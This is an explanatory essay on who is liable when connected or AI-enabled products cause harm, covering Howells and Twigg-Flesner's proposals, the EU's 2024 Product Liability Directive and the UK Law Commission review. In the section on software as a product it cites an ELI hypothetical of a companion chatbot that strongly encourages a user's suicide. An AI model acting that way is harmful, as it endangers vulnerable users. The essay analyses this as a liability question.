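# Geraint Howells and Christian Twigg-Flesner on liability for connected and AI-enabled products

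## Why connected products strain liability law

Product liability is the branch of private law that determines who pays when a product injures someone or damages their property. Its rules developed around products that are finished when they leave the factory, such as kettles, cars and toys. Many household products now consist of parts that several firms supply separately. The devices exchange data with each other and with online services, an arrangement called the Internet of Things (IoT). Artificial intelligence (AI) may control what the devices do, and some firms keep changing their parts for years after the sale.

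Geraint Howells and Christian Twigg-Flesner, two professors of consumer and commercial law, ask who should pay when a product of this kind causes harm. They have written about it jointly, separately and with two colleagues, Chris Willett and James Devenney. Their main works on the subject are:

- Howells, Twigg-Flesner and Willett, *Product Liability and Digital Products* (2017), on whether digital content should fall under the same rules as goods.
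- Howells, Twigg-Flesner and Willett, *Protecting the Values of Consumer Law in the Digital Economy* (final manuscript 2018), a case study of 3D printing.
- Twigg-Flesner, *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age* (2021), for the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts proposals for European law.
- Howells and Twigg-Flesner, *Interconnectivity and Liability* (2022), a handbook chapter on AI and the IoT.
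- Howells and Devenney, *Developing product liability networks for AI systems in the medical context* (2024).

The 3D-printing paper analyses UK law, but its argument also applies elsewhere, because much of the UK law on consumer goods came from the EU and other countries have similar rules.

### How a claim works

Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), the EU's first product liability law, introduced strict liability, meaning liability for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The UK implemented it in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. *Product liability refresh*, by the law firm BTO, sets out the requirements for a claim. There must be a product, which the 1987 Act defines as "any goods or electricity", including components and raw materials. The product must be defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Someone must have suffered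 an injury or damage to property other than the defective product itself. The claimant must prove that the defect wholly or partly caused the injury or damage.

If these conditions are met, the producer is liable. The term "producer" covers the maker of the finished product, the maker of a defective component, a firm that puts its own brand on someone else's goods, and the importer. A shop is liable under this regime only if it fails to tell the victim who the producer was.

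A producer can avoid liability by proving a defence. It is not liable if the defect did not exist when the product left its control, or if it supplied the product outside any business and without a view to profit. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The most disputed defence, the development risks defence, covers defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Because of it, Howells and colleagues call the regime only "quasi" strict for design flaws. The defence does not cover ordinary manufacturing faults, such as a weak car part or a foreign object in food.

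Two older routes run alongside this one, and a victim can use whichever fits.

| | 1985 Directive | Contract with a trader | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Anyone the product harms | The buyer | Anyone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care |
| Against whom | The producer or importer; the supplier as a fallback | The trader who supplied the item | Any party that was careless |
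| What the claimant proves | Defect, damage, causal link | Poor quality, unfitness for purpose or a false description | Carelessness, damage, causal link |
| Losses covered | Injury and damage to other private property | Poor quality itself, plus the losses that follow from it | Injury and damage to other property |

Negligence is by far the hardest kind of claim for a consumer because it requires proof of carelessness. A producer can reply that its procedures were sound, that its staff followed them, and that the one bad item was a fluke. A shop can defend itself even more easily, since most defects arise in production and the shop has usually done nothing careless.

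A contract claim for faulty goods is also strict. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a seller cannot escape liability by arguing that the fault arose in another company's factory. But only the buyer can bring the claim. In an example from Howells and colleagues, a family is injured because their car has defective brakes. The parent who bought the car can sue the seller in contract, but the rest of the family cannot. A contract claim is also of little use if the seller is insolvent.

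### One boiler, four firms

An invented example, not one from Howells and Twigg-Flesner, shows where these routes become difficult. A homeowner has a boiler from firm A and a thermostat from firm B. Firm C provides an AI control service that decides when the boiler fires and how hot it runs. Firm D runs the app platform that carries messages between the boiler, the thermostat and the control service. One evening the system installs an update. That night the boiler overheats, injures a guest and damages the home.

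Nobody in the house can tell what went wrong. C's model may have chosen a dangerous temperature. D's platform may have delivered the switch-off command an hour late. B's thermostat may have misread a message whose format the update had changed. Perhaps A should have fitted a cut-out that overrides outside instructions. Or each part may have worked as its maker specified, and only the combination was dangerous.

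The guest bought nothing and has no contract with any of the four firms. English law lets outsiders enforce a contract only if it provides for that or is meant to benefit them, and a contract for the sale of a boiler does neither for a guest. That leaves negligence and the 1985 Directive. In negligence, the guest has to show which firm was careless and what it did wrong. The Directive doesn't require carelessness, but the guest still has to identify a defective product and connect it to the injury. A and B plainly make products, but it was never clear under the Directive whether C and D do, since they supply only software and online services. The guest could sue all four, but each could blame the others, and the records that would show the cause are on the firms' own servers.

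The homeowner may have up to four contracts, but they offer unequal protection. If A and B sold their devices directly, they owe strict duties as to quality. If a court classed C's subscription as a service, C would owe only reasonable care and skill, which is a fault standard. The Act's quality standards for digital content depend on a price, so they do not apply if D's app is free or supplied in exchange for data. Under each contract, the homeowner also has to show that what that particular trader supplied fell short.

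### The argument of the 2022 chapter

In their 2022 chapter *Interconnectivity and Liability*, Howells and Twigg-Flesner consider cases where an IoT system does not perform as expected and someone suffers loss. According to the publisher's summary, they argue that linear liability, which follows one chain from a seller to its buyer or from a wrongdoer to its victim, no longer suffices. Contract, negligence and strict liability in tort are all forms of linear liability. Howells and Twigg-Flesner call for a more creative approach than many legal systems follow. They also argue that the values behind existing liability rules, above all consumer protection, should carry over to new digital technology, and that using such technology does not justify a lower level of liability than applies elsewhere.

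Keeping the old statutes does not guarantee the old level of protection. A guest injured by an old-fashioned boiler can recover from its maker without proving fault. If a guest injured by a connected boiler cannot work out whom to sue, protection has fallen even though the law has not changed.

The heating example supports a narrower claim than that linear liability is "no longer sufficient". If an engineer finds that A left out a cut-out that any boiler should have, the guest has an ordinary claim against A, and the other three firms hardly matter. Linear liability fails when no single product is defective on its own, or when finding the defective one costs more than the claim is worth. Nobody has good figures on how common those cases are.

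Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*. They see the development, deployment and use of AI as a process of cooperation rather than separate stages, and look for remedies in shared responsibilities and fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty like those a trustee owes). The Hoover Institution paper *Liability Rules in the Internet of Things* takes the opposite view. It predicts that traditional legal relations will serve the IoT well and encourage innovation, and argues that general rules can cope with rapid technical change. The disagreement is partly about facts, because the traditional rules need little change if investigators can usually trace a failure to one firm.

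### The need ethic and the five-step test

Howells and Twigg-Flesner make their fullest case for keeping the current level of protection in the 3D-printing paper. It rests on what Willett calls the need ethic, the view that consumer law should protect people who cannot easily judge risks, bargain or absorb losses. Willett contrasts this with an ethic of business self-interest and consumer self-reliance, under which firms limit their responsibilities and buyers look out for themselves. Howells and Twigg-Flesner prefer this contrast to the familiar one between fairness and freedom, because both of those words can be used to support either side. One can call it fair to favour business, and one can say that a truly free consumer would have insisted on protection.

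Strict liability follows fairly directly from the need ethic. Consumers rarely know how likely a product is to be defective, so under a fault-based rule they would not think to ask for a guarantee, and a single customer who did ask would have too little bargaining power to get one. When the product fails, the loss can be more than a household can bear, along with distress and lost time. A firm can insure against the loss or spread the cost over all its customers through a small price rise.

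Howells and colleagues doubt that online reviews weaken this case, even though reviews let buyers learn from each other and punish bad sellers. Reviewers are not experts, they often write before a hidden defect appears, and some are paid for praise. Howells and colleagues seem right about safety. The homeowner could not have learned from an app's five-star ratings what happens when an update changes a message format.

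From this the authors derive a general test for adapting law to an innovation:

1. Identify the values underlying the area of law.
2. Identify the rules that put those values into effect.
3. Ask whether the values should change. Are the risks larger or smaller than before? Are people better or worse able to look after themselves? Would keeping the values seriously threaten innovation?
4. If the values should stay, see whether the existing rules can cover the new circumstances, either as they are or with adaptations that leave the regime basically intact.
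5. If only a radical change would preserve the values, find one that is workable and proportionate.

In 3D printing, where a machine builds an object in thin layers from a design file, most problems stop at step four. A manufacturer that uses 3D printers is still a manufacturer, and a high-street printing service still makes goods. Hobbyists who sell designs need a clearer rule. The authors borrow the example of a student who puts a design online for five dollars, sells one copy to her mother in three months, and then sells 20,000 in the next three without doing anything more. A test based on sales volume alone would make her a trader. The authors would instead consider how often she posts designs, how many different ones she offers and whether she advertises. Step five applies only where dealing with amateurs leaves a victim with nobody to sue. In those cases, the authors propose network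 liability, which places responsibility on a member of the production and supply network that traditional contract or tort rules would not reach.

Step three is easy to apply to the heating system, because neither the guest nor the homeowner can inspect C's model. The test does not settle whether step four is enough, which is the main point of dispute. It is also limited because the need ethic is about consumers, and a hotel chain that installs the same four components can bargain and insure. UK law already reflects this difference. A trader can exclude the strict quality standards in a sale to another business if the exclusion is reasonable, but never in a sale to a consumer.

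### Does strict liability deter innovation?

Under step three, industry can avoid strict liability only by showing that such liability would seriously threaten innovation. The argument is that a firm liable for every defect, however careful it was, will charge more, launch later or stay out of the market, and the public may lose products that would have done more good than harm. On this view, producers of new technology should be liable only for negligence, at least while the technology is young.

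Howells and colleagues reply that lawmakers should demand very strong evidence of a chilling effect before they lower protection. If standards fell for every innovation, the law would be in constant flux, and consumers would lose protection just as unfamiliar risks arrived. They also cite precedents. The biotechnology industry thrived even though its advocates asked for a negligence-only rule around 1990 and did not get one. Online selling showed no sign of suffering when lawmakers gave shoppers rights to information and cancellation. The use of 3D printing for consumer goods has grown quickly under strict liability.

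The industries in these precedents survived protective rules, which is good evidence against the claim that strict liability stops innovation. The precedents are thin evidence on whether it slows innovation, because nobody can observe the biotechnology sector that would have grown up under negligence, or count the products that firms quietly dropped. Online selling is the weaker example, since a right to cancel an order is a much lighter burden than liability for physical injury, and may even have helped sellers by reassuring customers. The biotechnology comparison also needs a qualification that Howells and Twigg-Flesner supply elsewhere in the paper: under the 1985 Directive, producers generally had the development risks defence, which covers the unknown hazards a new science can create. Their conclusion therefore depends on their choice of who has to prove the effect on innovation.

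Howells and Twigg-Flesner concede one case, that of an amateur who sells a single design for profit. The seller can face strict liability for an injury, probably without insurance, and that prospect may put some hobbyists off. They consider a category of "micro-producer" with capped liability, but find that it would create two unclear boundaries to police, one between micro-producers and full producers and one between micro-producers and outright hobbyists. They settle for keeping the rule and perhaps running an education campaign. Small software firms are now in a similar position. The Austrian developer Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks the new EU liability rules matter more to small firms that build software than the EU's AI Act does. He still plans to start testing his own app with users in mid-December, days after the rules take effect. One developer's plans are little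 evidence of whether strict liability deters small producers, though he is the kind of producer the objection concerns.

Members of the European Parliament are having the same dispute. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules in October 2026. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That answer is incomplete, because the AI Act regulates how firms build and deploy systems and gives an injured guest no right to compensation.

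### The 2024 Directive and its start date

The EU has already chosen to keep strict product liability and widen it. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) replaces the 1985 Directive and, as the EU explains in the recitals, counts software as a product however a firm supplies it. The original text applied to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) changed this to after 8 December, which closed a one-day gap, since member states must have their national laws in place by 9 December. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 Directive. That law allows claims for up to ten years after the producer first supplied the item, so courts will be applying it well into the 2030s.

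Many states are late in implementing the EU Product Liability Directive. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed a law that takes effect on 9 December. The Bundestag vote was scheduled for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes the law as Germany's first thorough revision of product liability since 1989. In Austria, Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament.

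Delay in implementing the Directive disadvantages victims, because a directive binds the state and a private person cannot normally enforce it against a private company. Unless Austria's eventual law applies retroactively, an Austrian guest hurt by a heating system that goes on sale on 10 December would have to rely on the old national statute. The courts must read that statute in line with the new Directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

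The UK as a whole will not transpose the 2024 Directive because it has left the EU, though BTO notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the 1987 Act partly with AI in mind. Northern Ireland, however, must also implement the Directive by 9 December, as the law firm CMS points out in *Transposition Time Updates*. The same four firms could then face different liability rules for the same heating system in Liverpool and in Belfast.

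## When software counts as a product

Strict liability under the 1985 Directive applies only to products. If an app, a cloud service or an AI model is not a product, an injured person who did not buy it usually has to prove negligence. For an AI model, that means showing what a competent developer would have done differently in choosing the training data or testing the model. If the model is a product, the claimant does not have to prove that the developer was at fault.

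Legislators in the 1980s were thinking of physical goods and did not mention software. Its status was also unclear in English contract law. Howells and colleagues recount in the 3D-printing paper that courts sometimes treated a program on a disk as part of the disk, and therefore as goods. When a program came over a network, it was unclear whether the supplier owed a strict duty or only reasonable care. In 2015 Parliament imposed strict duties in consumer contracts but did not change the tort rules. A consumer who buys a faulty design file and prints a dangerous object therefore has a strict claim against the seller of the file, but a friend who receives the same file as a gift does not.

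### Information and products

Howells, Twigg-Flesner and Willett (2017), in *Product liability and digital products*, proposed basing strict liability on what a digital item does, regardless of its medium. They would exclude mere information, whether on paper or on a screen, but include any app or program that does more than inform and whose defects can cause material harm. They thought courts could already reach this result by reasonably interpreting the 1985 Directive to include such software.

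On this view, a publisher is not strictly liable for a wrong dosage in either an e-book or a printed book. A program that controls an insulin pump, however, is a product whether the clinic installs it from a disk or downloads it.

Howells and his two colleagues were more guarded about UK law in the 3D-printing paper. They found it unclear whether a design file, or any digital content, is a "product" under the 1987 Act, and they wanted lawmakers to clarify or extend the Act. They presented this as a modest step, since producers are already strictly liable for tangible products, and pointed out that Australian consumer law counts software as goods. The courts may well have been able to read the Act broadly enough to cover digital content, but an injured person would have had to pay for a test case.

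### Why a design file is more than information

Howells and colleagues reject the description of a 3D printer's design file as information that a machine reads. That description makes the file look like a hard case for the 2017 distinction, because negligence would then be the proper standard, as it is for careless advice. They argue that the law treats advice leniently because someone who receives incorrect information decides how far to trust it, perhaps from experience or intuition, and then chooses how to use it. That independent judgement is a reason for the source to bear less than strict responsibility.

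The owner of a 3D printer only feeds the file into the machine, and the file then directly controls how the printer builds the object. Howells and colleagues conclude that the law should treat a defective file like a defective physical part that spoils another product.

The contrast is clear at the extremes but blurred in between. A cook who follows a recipe to the gram exercises little judgement, while a hobbyist who checks the wall thickness in a design file before printing exercises a good deal.

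AI advice is hard to classify. Suppose a woman photographs a mole and asks an AI system whether she should see a doctor. The system tells her not to worry, so she stays at home, and the mole turns out to be cancerous. She read the output and made the decision herself, without a machine acting on it. On the face of it, she is in the same position as the reader, and the developer should be liable only for carelessness.

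The reasons behind the argument support the opposite conclusion. A reader can weigh ordinary information against some experience, but she used the system because she could not judge the mole herself. The need ethic, which is concerned with people who cannot easily assess risks, would favour strict liability here. The 2017 test does not decide the matter either, because the system's output is information but the system analysed her photograph rather than just passing information on. If she had let the system cancel her appointment by itself, the case would look much more like the design file. Whether the same model counts as a product could therefore depend on how much its user let it do.

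American courts have a similar problem when they ask whether an AI system's informational output functions like a tangible product. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product*, 2026), Mark Geistfeld of New York University objects that this method lacks a foundation, because nobody has properly explained why tangibility should matter to the choice between negligence and strict liability. The design-file argument supplies at least part of an explanation, which is that a tangible product usually causes damage without anyone first having to believe any information.

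At a February 2021 webinar where Twigg-Flesner presented his *Guiding Principles*, Piotr Machnikowski, a law professor at the University of Wrocław, accepted that producers should in principle remain strictly liable for defects but questioned whether this holds for intangible goods (European Law Institute, *ELI Webinar on Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive*, 2021). A later paper of which he is a main author, the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), offers a possible reason for his doubt. According to the paper, defects are the exception in traditional products, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. If every harmful error were a defect, developers would come close to insuring their users.

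The law requires only the safety that the public is entitled to expect, which is less than perfection. A court must still decide how many wrong results the users of a skin-cancer app should put up with.

### What the 2024 Directive adopted

The EU legislature reached the same conclusion as the 2017 chapter. Article 4 of the 2024 Directive lists software among the products it covers, and the recitals give operating systems, firmware, computer programs and AI systems as examples. The Directive covers software whether it is stored on a device, accessed over a network or run in the cloud. It also covers "software as a service", where customers use a program that stays on the provider's servers. It excludes free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity.

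Information is not a product, so the contents of media files and e-books are excluded, as is source code by itself. Digital manufacturing files count as products because they contain the functional information needed to produce a tangible item. Howells and colleagues wanted this result for design files. The European Law Institute believes that its work, including Twigg-Flesner's 2021 principles, "visibly inspired and informed" the Commission's proposal and the final text.

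The Directive also excludes services, except for a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, which counts as a component. But it treats software as a service (SaaS) as a product, and this is hard to distinguish from a genuine service because almost every online service runs on software. The drafters deliberately left "software" undefined, and other EU legislation does not define the boundary either.

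### Who is using the software?

The ELI's 2026 paper is an attempt to draw that border. Its main authors are Bernhard Koch, Christiane Wendehorst and Machnikowski, and Twigg-Flesner is one of four further authors, so its positions are not simply his. The group was responding to litigation in the United States, where claimants have filed thousands of suits against providers of social media and AI chatbots. In one of them, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the defective or negligent design of their platforms. The group expects similar cases in Europe and sees three ways they could come under the 2024 Directive.

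The first route is open if the offering is itself software that the provider makes available for others to use. The European Law Institute starts from a comparison with cars. A dealer who sells a defective car supplies a product, while a taxi firm that carries a passenger in the same car supplies a service. Strict liability suits the sale because the car leaves the maker's hands before the customer uses it, so the maker can look for defects beforehand. For software, the group proposes to ask who is primarily the user, and offers four questions for finding out. It applies them to a companion chatbot and to the content-moderation system of a social network. It gives only its conclusions on these two, but the answers would run roughly like this:

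| | Companion chatbot | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose this software over other means? | The consumer | The platform |
| Who decides when and how often it runs? | The consumer | The platform |
| Who enters the prompts or other input? | The consumer | Mostly the platform |
| Who first checks the output? | The consumer | The platform, if anyone |

In the chatbot example, a lonely person asks the chatbot for advice, it strongly suggests suicide, and the person is severely injured in an attempt. The group regards this chatbot as clearly a product. In the other example, the moderation software fills someone's feed with only negative posts, and the person becomes depressed and attempts suicide. The moderation may be one part of a wider service, in which case the first route may not be available.

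Whether software counts as a product can depend on who the defendant is. If a hospital uses a medical AI system that misses a patient's cancer, the system is a product in a claim against its developer, but the hospital has provided a service. If the patient uses a skin-cancer app at home, no hospital is involved, and the app is a product in a claim against its developer.

A platform whose moderation counts as a service may still be liable by the second route, as the manufacturer of software it built for its own use. The group relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 case in which one hospital made a defective fluid and another hospital under the same authority used it to treat a patient. The Court of Justice held that product liability applied although nobody had sold the fluid. In a 2011 case, by contrast, a hospital was not liable as a producer for a defective heated mattress because another firm had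 made it. By analogy, a platform that develops its own moderation system, or commissions one, could be strictly liable for it. If the platform uses someone else's finished system, the claim would be against the developer. The injured person usually could not know who had developed the system.

The third route starts from the app people use to reach the service. The app is clearly software, and the service might count as a component that makes the app unsafe. The group itself wonders whether this is too far-fetched.

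### Displayed and generated information

The fourth question in the table is hard to reconcile with the design-file argument. In the 3D-printing paper, a person who assesses information before acting on it takes over some of the responsibility, which favours a fault standard. But in the ELI paper, assessment of the output by the software's user favours strict liability for the software's maker.

The European Law Institute escapes a contradiction by treating information as a separate question and keeping the exception for it narrow. The leading case is *Krone* (2021), in which the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The group compares this with a system that merely displays what someone has fed into it. It separates such cases from harm due to the system's own functions, using three versions of one accident, in which a social-media user injures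 their skin with a horseradish poultice:

- Another user has posted the recipe and typed eight hours instead of eight minutes. The platform merely displays the post, so there is no product liability.
- The platform's AI system writes the recipe itself, from various sources, and gives the time as eight hours. The platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system.
- Many users have posted the correct time, but the system has wrongly learned to show only the longest treatments. The system did not write the mistake, but its selection caused the injury, so the exception does not apply.

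The answer for the woman with the mole is therefore clearer than in the earlier work. The app is a product because it generated its advice as part of its function, even though she was free to ignore that advice. Her decision still matters when she has to prove that the defect caused the harm. The group warns that causation, which is decided under national law, can be an obstacle if the output only prompted a human to act.

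The distinction between displaying content and generating it seems sensible for social media. It will be harder to apply to chatbots that search the web, since a single answer may quote one page word for word, summarise a second and add something found in neither. A claimant would have to show which part caused the damage.

### What remains for the Court of Justice

The group calls its test tentative, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Directive. The European Law Institute leaves the court four main points:

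- where software as a service ends and a genuine service begins;
- whether *Veedfald* extends to software that is closely interwoven with a service, such as a moderation algorithm;
- whether a service can really count as a component of the app that gives access to it;
- whether judges may decide if software is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits.

The second point matters most for social networks. If the court confines *Veedfald* to things like fluids and machines, which can be examined separately from the treatment, a platform could build a harmful moderation system and be liable only in negligence and under whatever other laws apply.

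National courts will have to apply the definition of defect and decide, for instance, whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot never encourages suicide. The Directive covers psychological damage only if it is medically recognised, and it does not cover purely financial loss, such as money lost through flawed investment software. Many American claimants complain of anxiety or loss of enjoyment of life, and much of that harm would fall outside the Directive even if the platform were a product.

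### The 1987 Act and the Law Commission's review

In Great Britain the old definition still applies. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported body that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the taskforce thinks a purely software AI system is unlikely to be "goods" under the 1987 Act. A robot containing AI is covered. Another firm, Mills & Reeve, concludes that strict liability is unlikely to apply to most of the AI tools that professionals use.

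The statement does not bind judges, but it makes the generous 2017 interpretation look less likely to succeed in an English court. It also leaves a gap that is hard to defend, because the developer of a faulty model could be strictly liable when the model runs inside a robot but liable only for carelessness when the same model sends its commands from the cloud.

The Law Commission wants to close this gap. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the provisional definition of "product" in the consultation that opened on 8 October 2026 would include software and AI systems, whether supplied inside a physical object or digitally. A download would count as a supply. Howells and colleagues asked for this clarification in the 3D-printing paper.

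The provisional definition also explicitly includes the design components and features of social media and other online platforms, which makes it clearer than the EU text on that point. A British court could ask whether a feed's design was defective without first deciding whether the platform was a service or whether a case about a hospital fluid applied to it. The Law Commission is also proposing a new framework for psychiatric harm, which such claims would need.

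Businesses are likely to resist some of this. *UK product liability* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that many in industry think the 2024 Directive has already shifted the balance towards consumers, with effects on litigation risk and on the price and availability of insurance. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Until Parliament acts on them, a bystander in Great Britain who is injured by a purely cloud-based AI service will probably have to prove that someone was careless.

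## Who pays when several firms contribute to a failure

Once software counts as a product, the guest injured by the connected boiler may have four producers to sue, but that is little help if each can blame the other three. Howells and Twigg-Flesner propose network liability, which extends responsibility to firms that the ordinary rules would not reach. They developed the idea with Willett for 3D printing, where the missing defendant is usually an amateur, but it predates that work. Howells and colleagues cite a 2002 article by Bradgate and Twigg-Flesner, *Expanding the Boundaries of Liability for Quality Defects*, for its detailed analysis of network liability, and they treat the article as the seminal argument for making producers strictly liable for poor quality.

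### The gap that hobbyists leave

Suppose a hobbyist designs a wall bracket, pays a printing shop to make it and sells it through an online platform. If the bracket snaps and causes no other loss, nobody is strictly liable to the buyer. The hobbyist is not a trader, so traders' quality standards do not apply. The shop is a producer, but product liability excludes damage to the defective item itself. The platform only brought buyer and seller together.

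If the bracket falls on someone, the victim can at least sue the shop. The victim loses even that claim if the hobbyist prints the bracket at home and sells it at cost, because a producer who acts outside any business and without seeking a profit has a defence. Buyers cannot easily guard against this online, where they often can't tell that the seller is a private individual, as they usually can at a car-boot sale, and where the designer may be someone they never deal with.

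Howells and colleagues would make the printing shop liable for poor quality as well as for injury. They would also make the platform strictly liable for the safety or quality, or both, of what hobbyists sell through it. Shops and platforms usually have more money than the buyer or the hobbyist, they can insure, and the platform profits from the hobbyists' sales. Howells and colleagues admit that this would be a radical break with tradition. The UK government and the EU have rejected or ignored the case for making producers strictly liable for poor quality, and English courts refuse claims for poor quality even against careless producers.

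Howells and Twigg-Flesner cite section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974 as a precedent. A consumer who buys something faulty by credit card can claim from the card company on the same terms as from the seller, generally if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The card company neither made nor sold the item, but it earns from the transaction and can afford to pay. It can then recover the money from the seller.

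Section 75 is only a partial precedent for the platform's liability, because it extends to another party a liability that the seller already has, and a hobbyist may have none. In that case, lawmakers would have to treat the hobbyist as a trader for the purpose of the claim against the platform, and the platform could not then recover the money from the hobbyist, who never owed it.

### Sharing the cost

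A rule about who compensates the consumer does not settle who ultimately bears the loss. The bracket passed through both a shop and a platform, and Howells and colleagues concede that lawmakers would have to decide whether one or both should be liable. They sketch two ways of spreading the cost. One is a collective fund that repays whichever firm compensated the consumer. The other, which they think might be simpler, is an insurance fund from which consumers claim directly, paid for by a small surcharge on every 3D printer and every professionally printed item.

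A compensation fund would be simpler for the victim, who would not have to pick a defendant, but it would put less pressure on firms to be careful. If every printing shop pays the same surcharge, a shop that checks its work pays as much as one that doesn't. The fund could charge more to firms with bad records, or sue the firm responsible, but somebody would then have to find out which firm that was, an expense the fund was largely meant to avoid.

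### From 3D printing to connected devices

The hobbyist argument applies to the IoT only in marginal cases, since businesses supply the boiler, the thermostat, the control service and the app. It would matter if the homeowner ran the heating on an enthusiast's free open-source script found online, because the 2024 Directive would not cover that script.

Howells and colleagues also argue for network liability because the source of a defect is increasingly hard to locate, which makes a consumer's claim harder to prove. This reason applies fully to the heating system, and the insurance fund would be easy to apply there too. With invented figures, a €2 surcharge on a million heating systems a year would raise €2 million, enough to compensate 20 injuries at €100,000 each, before running costs.

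Deciding who belongs to the network is harder for connected devices than for printed objects. The hobbyist chose the printing shop and the platform, but a homeowner may have assembled the heating system alone, and the thermostat maker may never have heard of the control service. Making the thermostat maker pay for the control service's mistakes would do little to make the service more careful, and would give the maker a reason to block outside services from its thermostat.

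D is a better candidate, because it connects the other firms' products and earns money from doing so. Howells and colleagues suggest there may be a case for similar liability on Uber and Airbnb, which also take an active part in other people's transactions and profit from them. But D could easily be the smallest of the four firms, and then the deep-pockets argument would support holding another firm liable.

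Medical AI raises the same questions. Howells and Devenney compare negligence, the old and new product liability rules, and a strict regime that the EU considered for high-risk AI. They prefer strict liability for all products, but also call for considering network liability or an insurance-based solution, which they regard as even more ambitious.

If an AI system missed a tumour on a scan, for example, the network might consist of the model's developer, the scanner's manufacturer, the hospital that chose the system and the radiologist who accepted its result, and it would have to settle who pays. This example is not part of Howells and Twigg-Flesner's proposal. Medical Protection warns in *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) that clinicians who use AI risk bearing all the legal responsibility when a patient comes to harm.

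If the hospital paid first and then recovered the money from the developer, the patient would have an obvious defendant and the radiologist would no longer be the easiest target. A fund would also have a precedent, since NHS trusts in England already pool the cost of negligence claims through a scheme they pay into. Setting the developer's share would be difficult, because the same model may be reasonably safe in a hospital that double-checks its results and dangerous in one that doesn't.

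### Joint liability in the 2024 Directive

The EU legislature did not adopt network liability. It kept liability for defective products and widened the circle of firms that answer for them. In the official text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), these are the main provisions for a joint failure:

- **Article 8** makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable. The maker of a defective component is liable as well if the component made the product defective and was within the product manufacturer's control. Components include software and the essential digital services that the Directive calls related services.
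- **Article 9** lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made the claim plausible.
- **Article 10** leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds several presumptions.
- **Articles 12 and 14** allow the victim to recover the whole loss from any one of the liable firms. That firm can then seek contributions from the others under national law, which lawyers call recourse.
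- **Article 13** prevents a firm from paying less because a third party also contributed to the damage.

Article 13 achieves much of what network liability would. If the guest can show that the boiler was defective and helped to cause the injury, A owes the full sum, even if a late message from D also contributed and D is not liable under the Directive.

How much A, the boiler maker, owes for other firms' defects depends on "manufacturer's control". A controls a component's connection to the boiler if A connects it or consents to someone else doing so. According to the recitals, A does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending a brand. A can therefore profit from an open interface without being responsible for the services that use it, but takes on a legal risk by formally certifying them.

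The disclosure rule helps claimants get logs that sit on the firms' own servers. A court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. But the duty to disclose falls on defendants, so a guest who wants the logs of all four firms has to sue all four, unless national law offers another way to get them. In countries where the loser pays the winner's legal costs, a guest who wins against one firm and loses against the other three could spend much of the compensation on those three firms' costs.

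A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence that it had to disclose, if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that defect. In technically complex cases where proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

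### Dividing a loss of €100,000

Assume the guest's injury causes losses of €100,000 and the 2024 Directive applies to everything in the house. The guest must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link against each firm, with the help of the presumptions. The homeowner has a separate claim for damage to the home, but not for a defective boiler itself.

A is the obvious first defendant. A court judging the boiler's safety must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it, so a boiler that obeys any outside command, however dangerous, may itself be defective. Overheating could also plausibly count as an obvious malfunction, and A would then have to disprove the defect.

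B is liable if its thermostat was unsafe, for example because it misread messages it should have been able to handle. C's control service is software and therefore a product. D's app is a product too, but the message relay behind it may be only a service. If so, D is liable for the relay only if the relay is a related service that made a manufacturer's product defective and was within that manufacturer's control.

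The table shows the outcomes for A and C, the two likeliest defendants. The 30/70 split is invented, since national law decides the shares.

| What the court finds | Who owes the guest €100,000 | Who bears the loss after recourse | If A pays and has waived recourse against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the boiler was defective | A | A | A bears it all |
| Only C's software was defective, and A had integrated it | A or C | C | A bears it all |
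| Only C's software was defective, and A had not consented to the connection | C | C | Does not arise |
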